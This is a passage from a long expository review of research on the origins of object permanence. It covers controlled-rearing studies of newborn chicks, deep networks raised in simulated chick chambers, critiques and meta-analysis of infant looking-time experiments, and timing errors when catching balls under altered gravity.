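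Marcus found large effects three times in a row in groups of 16, but many laboratories later looked for them and did not find them. This affects how much we can rely on the teaching experiments. Two other recent projects of the same kind also failed to confirm well-known findings about infants, although an earlier one confirmed that infants prefer the way adults talk to babies. The lessons about covers and lopsided boxes come from Baillargeon and her collaborators, who have found the same pattern with two different rules. Until other laboratories repeat these experiments with larger groups, the least certain findings are that some conditions blocked learning, because a small study can miss learning that took place.

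## From 1995: animals raised without normal visual experience

Baillargeon's youngest infants had seen ordinary rooms for two and a half months before she tested them, so they could have learned their expectations about hidden objects from that experience. Researchers can't keep a baby in the dark, or raise one in a room where hidden toys reappear in the wrong place, but they can do both with chicks.

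Few animals other than chicks suit these experiments. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, so they cannot grow up without seeing one. A chick can walk on the day it hatches and needs no parental care. It also imprints, becoming attached to the first conspicuous thing it sees, usually the mother hen, and trying to stay close to it. Experimenters use this attachment to test the chick. They hatch it in darkness, let it imprint on a chosen object in an otherwise empty cage, then hide the object and record where the chick goes.

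### Triangles and screens

In *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) began with partly hidden objects. About 150 chicks arrived at the laboratory in closed dark boxes a few hours after hatching. Each then lived alone in a grey cage with a red cardboard triangle hanging at head height. On the third day, each chick spent six minutes in a similar cage with a different figure at each end.

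Some chicks chose between a triangle with a black bar across its middle and a triangle with its middle missing and the bar elsewhere. The two displays contained the same amounts of red and black. The chicks spent more time near the triangle with the bar across it, as though it were their complete triangle with something in front. They might have just liked compact shapes, so in another test the researchers split the bar in half and set the halves beside the gap in the broken triangle. This made the figure's outline continuous, although the background still showed through the middle. The chicks still preferred the covered triangle. These preferences were modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

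In a second experiment, 59 chicks grew up with either a partly covered triangle or just its visible pieces. The chicks raised with the covered triangle later preferred a complete one, and those raised with the pieces preferred the pieces. This is similar to the rod-and-block test, but four-month-old babies pass that test only when the rod moves, and the chicks' covered triangle did not move. The chicks in the first experiment had never seen anything cover their triangle before they were tested, so they are very unlikely to have learned from experience that covered things continue. Regolin and Vallortigara could not tell whether the ability came from a built-in tendency to see simple shapes, as the Gestalt psychologists thought, or from an innate conception of objects, as Spelke proposed.

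Vallortigara (2006) describes experiments in which trained pigeons responded only to the visible fragments of a partly covered shape, while mice responded as if they saw it whole. Regolin and Vallortigara suspected that the training explained the pigeons' results. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a cartoon character doesn't need to see the character as a whole, whereas a chick needs to recognise its mother when grass hides half of her.

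Chicks also search for things that are completely hidden, though not in every test. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the species, two-day-old chicks have some but not all of the skills of Piaget's stage 4, when babies begin to uncover hidden toys. In some experiments, chicks had trouble using the direction in which a ball they had imprinted on was moving when it disappeared to work out where it had stopped. In others, they chose the correct screen. The review suggests that chicks do better when a task involves a companion, which may reflect how much they want to find the object as well as what they know about it.

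Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, tested whether chicks take account of a hidden object's size. After the object a chick had imprinted on disappeared, the chick faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant. Only one could have hidden the object, and the chicks consistently went to that one, even if they had never touched or pecked the object. In Baillargeon's account, height is a variable that human infants have to learn about, but chicks seem to use it within days, with no practice at watching things disappear.

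Chicks also have a preference that bears on causality. In *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) found that chicks with no visual experience preferred to be near an object that moved by itself rather than one that moved because something had touched it. Human infants first distinguish such objects at about five months, by which time they could have learned to. The chicks had no chance to learn the difference, but they may approach whatever starts moving by itself without understanding that the other object was pushed.

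### A world where hidden objects change places

Justin Wood's laboratory automated this kind of experiment so that a computer could show the displays and record the chick's movements day and night. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues used this method to test whether experience could teach a chick that objects do not persist.

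Researchers first raised eight chicks that never saw one object hide another. The chicks hatched in darkness, and the researchers, wearing night-vision goggles, carried each one to its own chamber, which had monitors on two opposite walls. The food was loose grain, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape and does not behave like an object. For four days, each chick saw one red, three-lobed object moving around an empty virtual room.

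Tests began on the fifth day. The object appeared on the monitor farther from the chick, and when the chick approached, two panels rose from the virtual floor. On some trials, the object moved behind one of the panels. On others, a panel slid in front of the object and then back to its place, leaving the middle empty. The object stayed out of sight for two minutes while a camera recorded which panel the chick stood near.

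When the object had moved behind a panel, all eight chicks spent more of the first minute near that panel than near the other one. When the panel had moved instead, seven of the eight chose correctly. The preference was weak in the second minute. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so luck cannot explain an individual chick's success. The moving-panel trials resemble Piaget's invisible displacement task, although a chick could succeed by following whatever last covered the object.

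Another eight chicks spent their first four days watching the object go behind one of two panels thousands of times. After a wait of up to 20 seconds, both panels sank into the floor. The object was always where it had gone for four of the chicks, and always in the opposite place for the other four. Each rule held every time, so a chick that learned from what it saw could have learned either.

In the tests, the panels never sank, so the chicks got no further evidence. All eight spent more of the first minute near the panel the object had gone behind, although half of them had never seen the object reappear there. The neural network that Munakata and colleagues built learned to keep a trace of a hidden ball because the ball always came back from behind the barrier. A similar network trained on objects that swapped places would presumably have learned to predict the swap.

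The main weakness is that only four chicks saw the swaps. Each had enough trials to show clearly what it did, but four chicks are too few to show how many others would do the same. If a quarter of all chicks could learn the swap, a sample of four would include none of those chicks about one time in three. Wood and colleagues' first experiment agrees with earlier studies by other laboratories. Nobody appears to have repeated the second experiment, and the study seems to be available only as a preprint.

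The experiment also did not test whether chicks can learn an equally arbitrary rule about a hidden object, for example that it always comes back in a different colour. If they cannot, their failure to learn the swap is weak evidence about persistence in particular. The researchers measured only where the chicks went, and a chick was not penalised for going to the wrong panel. It may have been drawn to the place where it last saw the object even if it had learned that the object would reappear elsewhere. Some babies do something similar in the A-not-B task when they look at the correct place but reach to the other one.

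Soon after the preprint appeared, Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, proposed a cause of this kind. He accepted the results but doubted that they reveal a bias in how chicks learn. He suggested that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, might keep a map of places worth approaching. Seeing the imprinted object would mark a place on the map, and the mark would move with any movement the eye detected there. This would also explain the trials with the moving panel, because the mark would travel with the panel. Such a system would have evolved for a world in which objects persist, and it would keep working the same way whatever the chick saw.

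Byrnes called his idea a hunch, and nobody has tested it. If it is right, the chicks' behaviour is still innate, but more like a reflex than a belief about objects. The idea would also fit Spelke's suggestion that human newborns track objects with the same part of the brain.

### Objects that move in jumps

Chicks need some visual experience to develop object persistence, but they do not need to see objects disappear and come back. Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, found that chicks raised without seeing objects hidden searched correctly within their first few days. But chicks raised seeing an object jump from place to place did not develop object persistence.

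Chicks need to see objects move smoothly and slowly to develop many other abilities too. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists separating an object from its background, linking its colour with its shape, and recognising it from a new side. If an object moves too fast while a chick is learning what it looks like, the chick remembers it as distorted in the direction of movement. Chicks also need to see objects with surfaces. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with line drawings of objects failed to recognise them, whereas chicks raised with ordinary objects succeeded.

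If chicks naturally preferred slow objects, they would seek out the experience they need. Wood reported such a preference in 2017, but another group published *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* in 2020.

So a chick that sees an object jump in full view stops searching correctly, but one that sees evidence of thousands of hidden jumps still searches correctly. Wood and colleagues conclude that visible and hidden breaks in an object's path affect development differently. Smooth movement may activate or maintain an expectation that the chick already has. Alternatively, the visible jumps may have disrupted something else, since chicks raised with objects that move in jumps fail even simple tests of colour and shape. A chick that cannot form a stable impression of its object may have little reason to look for it, whatever it expects of hidden objects.

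### Activity in the eye before hatching

Chicks may have an expectation that they did not learn by seeing. Wood and colleagues suggest that it comes from the brain training itself in the egg. Long before a bird or a mammal can see, neighbouring cells in its retina fire together, and this activity spreads across the retina in waves. Each wave has a boundary, stays in one piece and moves along a connected path, much like the image of an object crossing the field of view.

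The waves could shape the brain through a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, if one nerve cell regularly fires just before another, the connection from the first to the second becomes stronger. Suppose that a wave passes over retinal cells A, B and C in turn, and each sends its signal on to the brain. Connections become stronger between the brain cells that respond to A and B, and between those that respond to B and C. Brain cells that respond to A do not become linked in this way to those that respond to the far side of the retina, because waves do not go directly from one to the other. After many waves, activity in one place prepares the brain for activity next to it a moment later. In computer simulations, networks that combine waves with this rule develop structure that helps them to see, even before they receive any pictures.

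Many brain circuits can change easily only during a limited early period. Wood and colleagues speculate that this period may have ended before hatching, in which case the expectation would be fixed by the time the chick saw its first object, and four days of contrary evidence could not change it. The effect of visible jumps is hard to explain this way, since an expectation fixed in the egg should survive those too, unless the jumps affected something other than persistence.

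The proposal also does not fully explain how a brain gets from smooth movement to persistence. No wave passes behind anything, so the waves cannot train a brain to keep track of something that has gone out of sight. Connections that favour smooth paths might keep some activity going after an object disappears, but Wood and colleagues did not simulate this or disrupt the waves to see whether chicks then failed to search.

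If the waves do have this effect, whether the expectation is innate depends on the definition. The brain would have adjusted its connections in response to a pattern of activity, which is how most neural networks learn. But the chick would have had no experience of objects, so the expectation would be innate on the usual definition. It would also not count as learned on Carey's view, which requires experience to serve as evidence, because a wave in a dark eye is not evidence about what lies outside the egg. This explanation lies between Spelke's early position, that natural selection supplies the principles, and the empiricist view that they come from general learning. The learning process would be general, but it would act on object-like patterns that the eye makes because of how it evolved.

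### Networks raised in a copy of the chick's cage

The same laboratory has used chicks to argue that some supposedly innate abilities are learned. In 2013 Wood raised 35 chicks, each with a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In their second week, the chicks chose between that object and an unfamiliar one. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, report that the chicks scored 79% when they saw the object from the familiar side and 69% when they saw it from new ones, with 50% expected by chance. Wood had concluded from this experiment that newborn brains already have the machinery to recognise objects from any side.

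Pandey and colleagues tested that conclusion by building a virtual copy of the chamber in a video-game engine. A simulated chick moved around inside it and recorded what it would see. The researchers trained neural networks on these images without labels, starting from random connections. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. They tested the classifier on a range of views left out of its training.

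With 10,000 pictures each, networks using five different learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%. Another network learned by treating pictures that came close together in time as similar, and a small version of it scored 52.5% before training, hardly better than guessing, and 77.2% afterwards. Networks that learned this way also tended to do worse on the same views as the chicks did, which suggests that their way of solving the task was not completely different from the chicks'.

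Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, therefore withdrew the earlier conclusion. They now think newborn brains have a powerful general ability to learn from sequences of views. The result also weakens the argument that chicks must have innate knowledge because they have seen so little. If the brain takes in ten images a second, a chick that sleeps half the time receives about 430,000 in its first day, whereas the networks never had more than 80,000. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) makes the same point about transformers, a type of network that starts with fewer assumptions about how pictures are arranged.

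The networks had some help that the chicks did not, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from eleven of the twelve ranges of views. Scores fell when the classifier saw only one range, but stayed above chance. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version with no labels at any stage, and most of those networks still responded differently to the familiar object. But the networks, unlike the chicks, did not have to decide where to go.

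Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, also gave their networks that task. They placed 312 simulated chicks in the virtual chambers and rewarded them only for finding something new or hard to predict. All the real chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the simulated ones did. In the recognition test, 87% of the real chicks recognized their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the simulated ones. The simulated chicks more often preferred whichever picture looked most like what they had already seen. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* describes a similar comparison in which the object appeared against new backgrounds. None of the artificial agents passed.

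These failures show that a network can learn to recognise an object from the available views without learning to use that ability. Real chicks develop almost identically, but the simulated ones varied greatly despite having the same design and surroundings. Imprinting may explain much of the difference, since it gives every chick the same strong reason to watch and follow one object. Samantha Wood (2026) takes a similar view in *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, arguing that perception and cognition can develop from flexible, general networks as long as the body they control has the right structure.

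None of this explains the chicks' search for hidden objects. A general learner can evidently learn to recognise an object from a new side using the images a chick sees. But a learner that adapts to whatever it sees should also have learned that hidden objects change places, and the four chicks who saw this happen did not. If networks trained on the same swaps learned to expect them, object persistence would be a better candidate for being innate than recognition is. Training some of the networks on simulated retinal waves first would show whether the waves can protect the expectation that objects persist from contrary evidence.

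### From chicks to babies

Birds and mammals process what they see in similar ways. Pandey and colleagues report that the two groups have related sensory circuits, with similar types of cells and connections, although bird brains arrange them in clusters and mammal brains in layers. Both also have retinal waves and spike-timing-dependent plasticity before birth or hatching. If a chick's brain can develop an expectation of persistence without the chick seeing anything disappear, then the expectation does not require the kind of learning Piaget described, or months of watching things come and go.

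But a chick, unlike a human baby, has to find its mother in the grass within days of hatching. Regolin and Vallortigara suggested that one reason newborn babies fail to see partly covered objects as whole is that humans are perhaps the least mature species at birth. Chicks may have evolved an ability that human babies learn by looking, or both species may have evolved the same ability, which develops more slowly in humans. Wood and colleagues leave open how far their result applies to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly.

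Finding an ability in more species does not show whether it is innate or learned if the animals have had ordinary lives. In *Evidence of object permanence, short-term spatial memory, causality, understanding of object properties* (2024), Schaffer, Widdig and colleagues tested 26 zoo animals from five species, including goats, zebras and rhinos. The animals found hidden food after delays of up to a minute and reliably followed falling food. But they had also spent years watching keepers bring food in buckets, so they may have learned these abilities.

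Mammals have the waves too, so human babies should be born with whatever abilities the waves can produce. Yet newborns who watch a rod move behind a block later respond as if they had seen two separate pieces. Either their eyes and brains are still too immature to use those abilities, or human babies need something more than the waves, which could be further growth or the sight of real objects.

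## From 1997: the dispute over what looking times show

The evidence for early knowledge in human babies comes mostly from how long they look at things. Since 1997, several psychologists have argued that long looks show much less than Spelke and Baillargeon think. Some objections concern a single display, such as the drawbridge, but others, if they are right, apply to almost every looking-time experiment.

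### Stored scenes and rich interpretations

The first general objection grew out of an experiment with toy rabbits, which Margoni and colleagues describe. In 1987 Baillargeon and Graber showed infants of five and a half months a rabbit moving back and forth behind a wide screen. The rabbit was either about as tall as the screen or half as tall. In the test, the screen had a window in its upper half, but neither rabbit appeared there as it passed. That is normal for the short rabbit but impossible for the tall one. The infants looked longer when the rabbit was tall.

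Ten years later, Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker argued that infants of this age do not reason about things they cannot see. In their account, a baby stores a record of each event it sees and compares the next event with what it has stored. A long look means only that the baby has found something it has not stored yet. They suggested that the infants had been following the rabbit's face. The tall rabbit's face was level with the window, so infants who followed it saw the window, which was new. Infants who followed the short rabbit's face looked lower and could miss the window.

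Baillargeon and Graber had already run a control that is hard to fit into this account. Before the test, some infants saw two tall rabbits standing still, one on each side of the screen, and on another trial two short ones. These infants then looked equally at the two test events, even though the window was just as new to them and still level with a tall rabbit's face. Presumably this was because two tall rabbits could produce the impossible event if each stayed on its own side of the window. The control is not decisive, since the extra displays gave the infants more time to take in the rabbits, which could have changed where they looked.

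An experiment that Kotovsky and Baillargeon published in 1994 is more convincing. Eleven-month-olds first handled a small, a medium and a large cylinder. They then watched the medium one roll down a ramp six times and hit a toy bug on wheels. For some infants the bug rolled to the middle of its track, and for others it rolled to the end. In the test, the small or the large cylinder sent the bug to the end. Infants who had seen the medium cylinder send it only halfway looked longer when the small cylinder did this than when the large one did. The other infants looked equally long at both. If infants were only comparing the test with a stored record, they should have found the small and large cylinders equally different from the medium one. To explain the result, a critic has to accept that infants use a rule linking size or weight to distance. Infants could have learned such a rule by watching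 things collide at home, so the experiment is evidence that they have an expectation but not that it is innate.

In 1998 Marshall Haith complained that researchers measured seconds of looking and then wrote about beliefs, reasoning and surprise. He wanted them to rule out simpler explanations, based on what infants see, before using such words. He also thought that a lingering sensory trace might let a baby react to a hidden object without understanding that the object still exists. Munakata's fading memory trace is a more detailed version of a similar idea.

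Margoni and colleagues agree that a longer look at an impossible event proves nothing until researchers have considered the plausible alternatives, and they admit that their review is not neutral. But they deny that the alternatives critics have proposed for particular experiments explain the results. Their position is simpler in that critics have needed a different explanation each time, such as a liking for movement in the drawbridge experiment and a habit of following faces in the rabbit experiment. However, Baillargeon also adds an assumption whenever infants fail to notice a violation, namely that they did not record the relevant detail. Her experiment with the joined screens is useful here because she correctly predicted a mistake that infants would make.

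### Had the babies seen enough?

Leslie Cohen, like Bogartz's group, thought that many infants entered the test still interested in the familiar event. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* reports how quickly infants of five, seven and twelve months came to prefer something new. They saw pairs of items, one of which stayed the same from trial to trial while the other changed. Older infants needed fewer trials before they preferred the new item three times in a row, and premature infants needed more trials than full-term infants at every age. A fixed number of showings might therefore be enough for a one-year-old to prefer the new event but leave a five-month-old still interested in the familiar one.

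This could explain Wynn's experiment with dolls, which Bogartz's group had found hardest to explain. The impossible number of dolls was always the number that infants had seen at the start: one when a hand added a doll, and two when a hand took one away. In 2002 Cohen and Marks proposed that infants preferred the number they had seen first and also tended to look longer at more dolls. Later experiments have mostly reproduced Wynn's result, but this does not show which explanation is right.

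Margoni and colleagues reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of the showings before the test. In an ordinary habituation experiment, infants have no reason to prefer either event until one has become familiar, so the showings are essential. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the showings only introduce the parts of the event or supply information that makes one outcome impossible. Some experiments, such as the one with the box released in midair, leave them out. The reply is a good defense of those experiments, since infants have not become familiar with anything in the laboratory, but not of experiments in which the impossible event repeats what infants have already seen.

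In 2022 Markus Paulus argued that researchers should stop relying on the violation-of-expectation method. Critics often complain that infants sometimes look longer at the expected event, so researchers can explain either result. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended the method, which thousands of studies have used, as a valid measure of what infants know. Settling whether the effect is real and consistent required pooling the results.

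### Seventy-six experiments

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, screened 2,798 records and found 76 suitable experiments in 33 papers, five of them unpublished. The experiments included 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. From each one, the researchers took the looking times for the last showing before the test, the first expected test event and the first unexpected one. The expected event usually looked new, for example because a ball took a different path, so the increase in looking from the last showing to the expected event measured the infants' response to visual novelty. The further increase from the expected to the unexpected event measured their response to the violation.

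Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the last showing, and 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. To compare experiments with different looking times, the researchers expressed these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much looking times vary. The effects of novelty (0.24) and violation (0.29) did not differ reliably. Ratios between looking times fitted the data better than differences between them. On average, infants looked about 25% longer at the unexpected event. They did so in 62 of the 76 experiments, so the opposite result is less common than the complaint about either result suggests.

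The response to violations does not seem to be just a response to novelty, because the same conditions did not strengthen both. The novelty response was larger in experiments that habituated infants than in those with a fixed number of showings, and larger in infants who habituated quickly. Neither factor predicted the response to violations. That response was smaller in older infants, but age did not predict the novelty response. Kunin and colleagues do not conclude that the response to violations fades with age, because researchers may design subtler events for older infants.

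The same figures allow a test of Cohen's objection. If infants looked longer at impossible events because they still preferred what was familiar, the effect should be larger in experiments with a fixed number of showings, and it was not reliably larger. It should also be larger among infants who had not yet habituated. Infants in the fixed-number experiments who had not habituated did look slightly longer at the last familiar showing than at the new expected event, as Cohen would predict. But they looked about 12% longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and so did the infants who had habituated. The effect was also no larger in experiments where the unexpected event was the more familiar of the two. Familiarity may still explain some individual results, but it cannot be the general explanation.

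The analysis does not rule out other visual explanations. An unexpected event might contain more movement, or be more interesting to look at, without being newer, and a measure of novelty would not detect this. Judging by their titles, only about ten of the 76 pooled experiments concern what infants expect of objects, and most of the rest concern people's goals and actions. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two kinds, but ten experiments are too few to show that there is none. The pool does not include the drawbridge or Spelke's falling balls. It also leaves out the experiments in which Bogartz and Schilling found a preference for the familiar, because their reports did not give all the averages and variances that the analysis needed.

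Unpublished failures could also have inflated the estimate. A test comparing small, imprecise experiments with larger ones showed that the imprecise ones reported larger violation effects. A second test, for a shortage of statistically unreliable results, found none. Correcting the average by each method gave 0.17 and 0.23, both smaller than 0.29 but reliably above zero.

### How many infants an experiment needs

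An effect of 0.29 is small compared with the number of babies in most experiments. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when it does not. When each infant sees both events, the number of infants needed is approximately

*n* = (2.8 / *d*)² + 2,

where *d* is the average difference in looking divided by the standard deviation of the infants' differences. If *d* is 0.29, the answer is about 95. The experiments in the pool had an average of 25.

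Many of the classic experiments compared groups of 16 or fewer infants. In a single group of 16, the average difference has to reach about 0.53 standard deviations to count as reliable. If the true difference is 0.29 standard deviations, about one experiment in five will reach that threshold, and those that do will overestimate the effect by at least 80%. This may be one reason why larger repeats of small infant experiments tend to find smaller effects.

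This calculation assumes that 0.29 is measured in units of the infants' differences, whereas the researchers divided by the spread of looking times themselves. The two units are equal only if an infant's looking times on the two events have a correlation of 0.5. In general,

*d* = 0.29 / √(2 − 2*r*),

where *r* is that correlation. The looking times of individual infants in the pool suggest that *r* is nearer 0.25. In that case *d* is 0.24, an experiment needs about 140 infants, and a group of 16 detects the effect about one time in seven.

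Small experiments can have a better chance of detecting an effect than the pooled data suggest. The pool used only the first test event of each kind, but experiments often average over two or three, which gives a steadier score for each infant. Effects also vary between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. An experiment with a clearer display might have a true effect of 0.5, which a sample of 16 infants would detect a little under half the time. A positive result from one small experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants have an expectation, and a negative result is even weaker evidence that they lack one. This matters for Baillargeon's account, which often depends on infants succeeding at one age and failing a month or two earlier.

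### Pupils, glances and the infant brain

Other measures might show whether a long look reflects surprise. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light, so experimenters can show infants the same final picture after different events, which keeps the brightness equal, and compare their pupils. In their 2020 pupil study, Pätzold and Liszkowski showed infants a toy moving into an open doorway on a screen. The toy either stopped there or carried on out of view. The door closed for two seconds, then opened to reveal the toy or an empty space. The empty space was unexpected only if the toy had stopped in the doorway.

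The pupils of 19 infants aged 18 months were larger when the doorway was unexpectedly empty, but those of 28 ten-month-olds were not. The difference between the two ages was not quite reliable. Neither group's pupils were larger when a toy appeared in a doorway that should have been empty. The researchers noted that introductory showings, which the infants did not have, might have given the ten-month-olds a reason to keep track of the toys. An earlier pupil study of the drawbridge also found no sign of surprise at ten months.

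Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months. The infants saw expected outcomes and violations of solidity, cohesion, number and the way people act, and their pupil responses did not differ reliably between the two in any of the four areas. The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance, and very few of the many other analyses they then tried gave a reliable result. A further test found that the data differed slightly from chance, so they did not claim to have shown there was no effect. If the effect on pupils is about as strong as the effect on looking times, a study of 21 infants would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

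Infants sometimes react to violations in ways other than looking longer. Dunn and Bremner, in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, tested six-month-olds with new objects and violations. The infants looked longer at both, but looked more towards another person only after violations. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, a fast rhythm becomes stronger when an object disappears from a six-month-old's view. The increase is brief, so it may show only that the brain continues to represent the object for less than a second.

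In 2023 the psychologists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph raised a more general objection, based on how the brain develops. In adults the cortex, the brain's outer layer, helps to control movements of the eyes, head and limbs. They argued that this control is missing at birth and develops slowly over the first year and beyond, so older structures beneath the cortex must produce most of the movements from which researchers infer what young babies think. If so, it is risky to assume that a baby's longer look at an impossible event comes from the same process as an adult's.

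The objection is strongest for the youngest infants and weaker for eleven-month-olds. It is more about where in the brain an expectation might reside than about whether infants have one. Spelke already suspects that newborns track objects with a structure beneath the cortex, and newly hatched chicks search correctly for hidden objects. An expectation that depends on such structures could still be innate, though it would be less like an adult's belief.

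### Repeating experiments in many laboratories

Better evidence about small effects requires more infants than one laboratory can usually test. Visser, Bergmann and colleagues (2022) presented ManyBabies, the network behind the large study of rule learning, as a way to make findings about infants more general. The network's fourth project repeated a well-known 2007 experiment in which infants preferred a character who helped another climb a hill to a character who hindered it.

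Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, of whom 567 provided usable data. Only 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an object that was not alive, and 55.85% of infants chose the one that pushed it up, which was not reliably different from chance or from the first result. The infants showed their preference by choosing a character, so the outcome does not count against looking times in particular. It does show that a famous result from small groups of infants can disappear in a large one, as the rule-learning result did.

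No project on this scale appears to have tested whether infants expect objects to be solid, to persist when hidden or to fall without support. A fifth ManyBabies project, announced in 2023, examines the shift from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones, so it bears on Cohen's objection but does not test what infants expect of physical objects. The closest work is by Shari Liu and colleagues, who tested solidity and support again over the internet with 80 infants. Large tests are becoming more practical. *An Asynchronous, Hands-Off Workflow for Looking Time Experiments With Infants* (Raz, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that does not need an experimenter to run each session.

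### Seeing or reasoning

Even if infants look longer at events because they are impossible, they may not be reasoning about them. In *Core Perception*, Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025) propose that much of what Spelke calls core knowledge is part of perception, in both infants and adults. On this view, a baby who looks longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a wall sees that something is wrong without reasoning about balls and walls, much as an adult sees one square launch another.

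Bai and colleagues base the proposal on adult vision. They argue that it represents the persistence, cohesion and solidity of objects and the causal relations between them, and that it does so quickly, automatically and in response to particular kinds of visual input. It also interacts with other parts of perception but takes no account of what the viewer knows, which psychologists call encapsulation. Examples include the wooden ball that seemed to launch Michotte's spot of light, and the moving dots that adults lose track of when the dots shrink to nothing. They think that vision represents number, geometry and social events in the same way. Their view also fits the explanation, which Hood and his colleagues doubted, that two-year-olds search in the wrong place for a ball because the children's early knowledge belongs to vision.

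Brain scans of adults give the proposal limited support at best. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, showed adults videos modelled on infant experiments, in which solid objects passed through one another or people took needlessly long routes. A first experiment with 17 adults found no consistent effect across the whole brain, so the researchers looked at selected regions and then repeated the test on 32 more adults. Early visual areas, which respond to features such as edges and movement, responded no differently to unexpected events than to expected ones. Regions active during many kinds of demanding task responded more to both physical and psychological violations. A region on the left side of the brain involved in predicting physical events responded more to the physical violations.

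So the adults' response was not a reaction to simple visual features. But perception involves more than the early visual areas, and an adult who sees a ball pass through a wall may start thinking about it within a second or two, while the scanner is still recording. The result is clearer evidence against Haith's kind of explanation than against that of Bai and colleagues, who argue that perception handles much more than edges and movement.

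If encapsulation holds in infants, information from outside the scene should not change how long they look. Two of Baillargeon's experiments suggest that it sometimes does. Infants who had glimpsed two tall rabbits showed no extra interest when a tall rabbit failed to appear in the window. The eleven-month-olds who watched the bug could take account of the cylinders' weight, which they had felt but could not see. Both experiments involved variables that infants learn to consider, height and weight. Perception could therefore supply the basic expectations about persistence and solidity, while infants reason with the variables they add later. This would not show whether the basic expectations are innate, because experience also shapes perception, but Bai and colleagues think they probably come from the genes.

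## From 2005: what people do when physical rules are broken

An infant in a looking-time experiment sees a ball pass through a wall only a few times, and walls at home are still solid. If walls kept letting balls through, the infant could change its belief about solid things and expect any of them to let balls through, or it could learn a local exception that applies only to this ball, this wall or this laboratory. People can also recalibrate an action, such as a catch, without changing their beliefs. These responses should produce different behavior. A changed belief should extend to new objects and places, while a local exception should stop at some boundary. A recalibrated action tends to outlast its cause, so the person makes the opposite mistake when conditions return to normal.

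### Catching a ball that does not speed up

In space, people experience a lasting change in a physical rule, because unsupported things do not fall. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) describes an experiment on the 1998 Neurolab space shuttle mission, in which Joseph McIntyre and colleagues had astronauts catch a ball that moved down towards the hand at a constant speed. On the third day of the flight, the astronauts began to move too early, as though they expected the ball to speed up.

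A simple model shows why. Suppose a catcher starts to move when the ball seems to be *τ* seconds away. To a catcher who expects Earth's gravity *g*, a ball moving at speed *v* seems *τ* seconds away when its distance is *vτ* + ½*gτ*². A weightless ball takes *τ* + *gτ*²/2*v* seconds to cover that distance, so the catcher starts *gτ*²/2*v* seconds too soon. If *τ* is 0.2 seconds, the error is 0.28 seconds for the slowest ball in the experiment (0.7 metres per second) and 0.07 seconds for the fastest (2.7 metres per second).

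On the ninth and fifteenth days the astronauts moved more smoothly but still started too early. They had felt weightless for two weeks and knew they were in orbit, so neither their senses nor their beliefs about gravity can explain the error. As of 2017, no other team had studied catching in space.

In 2005 Myrka Zago and Francesco Lacquaniti published a study of whether people on Earth could learn, with practice, to time weightless balls. Participants punched a ball that dropped behind a screen, guided only by an image of a ball moving down the screen. On some trials the image sped up normally, and on others it moved at a constant speed. People's timing on the constant-speed trials improved quickly but levelled off after five or six trials, and it stayed worse than for normal balls. Their timing of normal balls did not change, however many constant-speed trials they had.

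If practice had changed what people expected of gravity, their timing of normal balls should have got worse. They may instead have learned to wait longer before moving, which shortens the time over which they have to predict the ball's motion. In the model above, cutting *τ* from 0.2 to 0.12 seconds, which is close to the shortest delay between seeing and acting, reduces the error on the slowest ball from 0.28 to 0.10 seconds. If people waited longer only for constant-speed balls, that would explain why they improved and then stopped improving, and why nothing else changed.

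Critics pointed out that the real ball was moving faster than its image. On the slowest trials, people had 24 milliseconds to hit it, while the image suggested they had 214. Zago and colleagues replied that this mismatch nearly disappeared on the fastest trials, where people still punched too early. More recent work also suggests that practice has little effect. In *Task demands and visual context naturalness modulate gravitational expectation during ocular tracking*, people followed with their eyes and intercepted balls that moved under different levels of simulated gravity and disappeared for part of their flight. Their timing errors fitted an expectation of Earth's gravity, and their eye movements showed little sign of adapting.

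### Why the expectation is hard to shift

Jörges and López-Moliner explain these results with a "strong prior". A prior is what a person expects before looking, and the brain combines it with what the senses report, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If both vary in a bell-shaped way, the combined estimate of gravity is

(*m*/*σ*ₘ² + *s*/*σ*ₛ²) / (1/*σ*ₘ² + 1/*σ*ₛ²),

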